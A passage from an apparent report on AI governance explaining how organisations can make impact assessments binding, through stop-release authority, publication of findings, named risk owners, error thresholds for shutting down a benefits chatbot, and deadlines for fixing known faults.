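An organisation can commit itself to acting on its assessments without a new law, by deciding before an assessment starts who may stop a release and on what grounds. Assessors who lack the power to stop a release can only advise. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed the Smart Check pilot from the start, but the city went ahead with it. Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers. This would at least get the findings to someone who can act on them, although that person may also have the most to gain from launching on time.

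Publication lets outsiders apply pressure. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations were much less likely to resolve a criticism or abandon a system when they dealt with critics in private. But publication alone may achieve little. Xiao and colleagues point out that New York City requires employers to publish audits of their AI hiring systems, but not to correct the problems the audits find.

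Publishing findings can also make assessments harder to carry out. Assessors often need the organisation's cooperation to see a system before its release, and may lose that cooperation if they brief journalists. Young and Kneese suggest holding public sessions and releasing early findings, while keeping some meetings private for the people most at risk.

Each finding also needs a named person who has to deal with it. At the streaming company, problems could remain unresolved because one team noticed them and another controlled the system that caused them. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how providers of general-purpose AI should divide this work. The code requires them to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information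 and computing power. Ashar and colleagues add that companies can include this work in employees' goals and performance reviews, so that it counts alongside meeting a launch date.

A threshold specifies when a finding requires action. The benefits agency could require caseworkers to check 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot answers about disability benefits every month. If 30 or more misstated the rules, the head of the service would have to turn the chatbot off for that subject within a day. The agency should set the threshold before launch but allow the head of the service to act before errors reach it, because a single dangerous answer may justify a shutdown even if the other 999 are correct.

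If the agency launches with a known fault, it can set a date by which the owner must show that the fault is fixed or withdraw the feature, so that nobody forgets the repair. Abandoned projects need review conditions too, because organisations often revive them. Several practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisation to return to a project when it had more time or staff. Those extra resources would not remove a harm the assessors had already found, so the team should have to show what has changed before it starts again.
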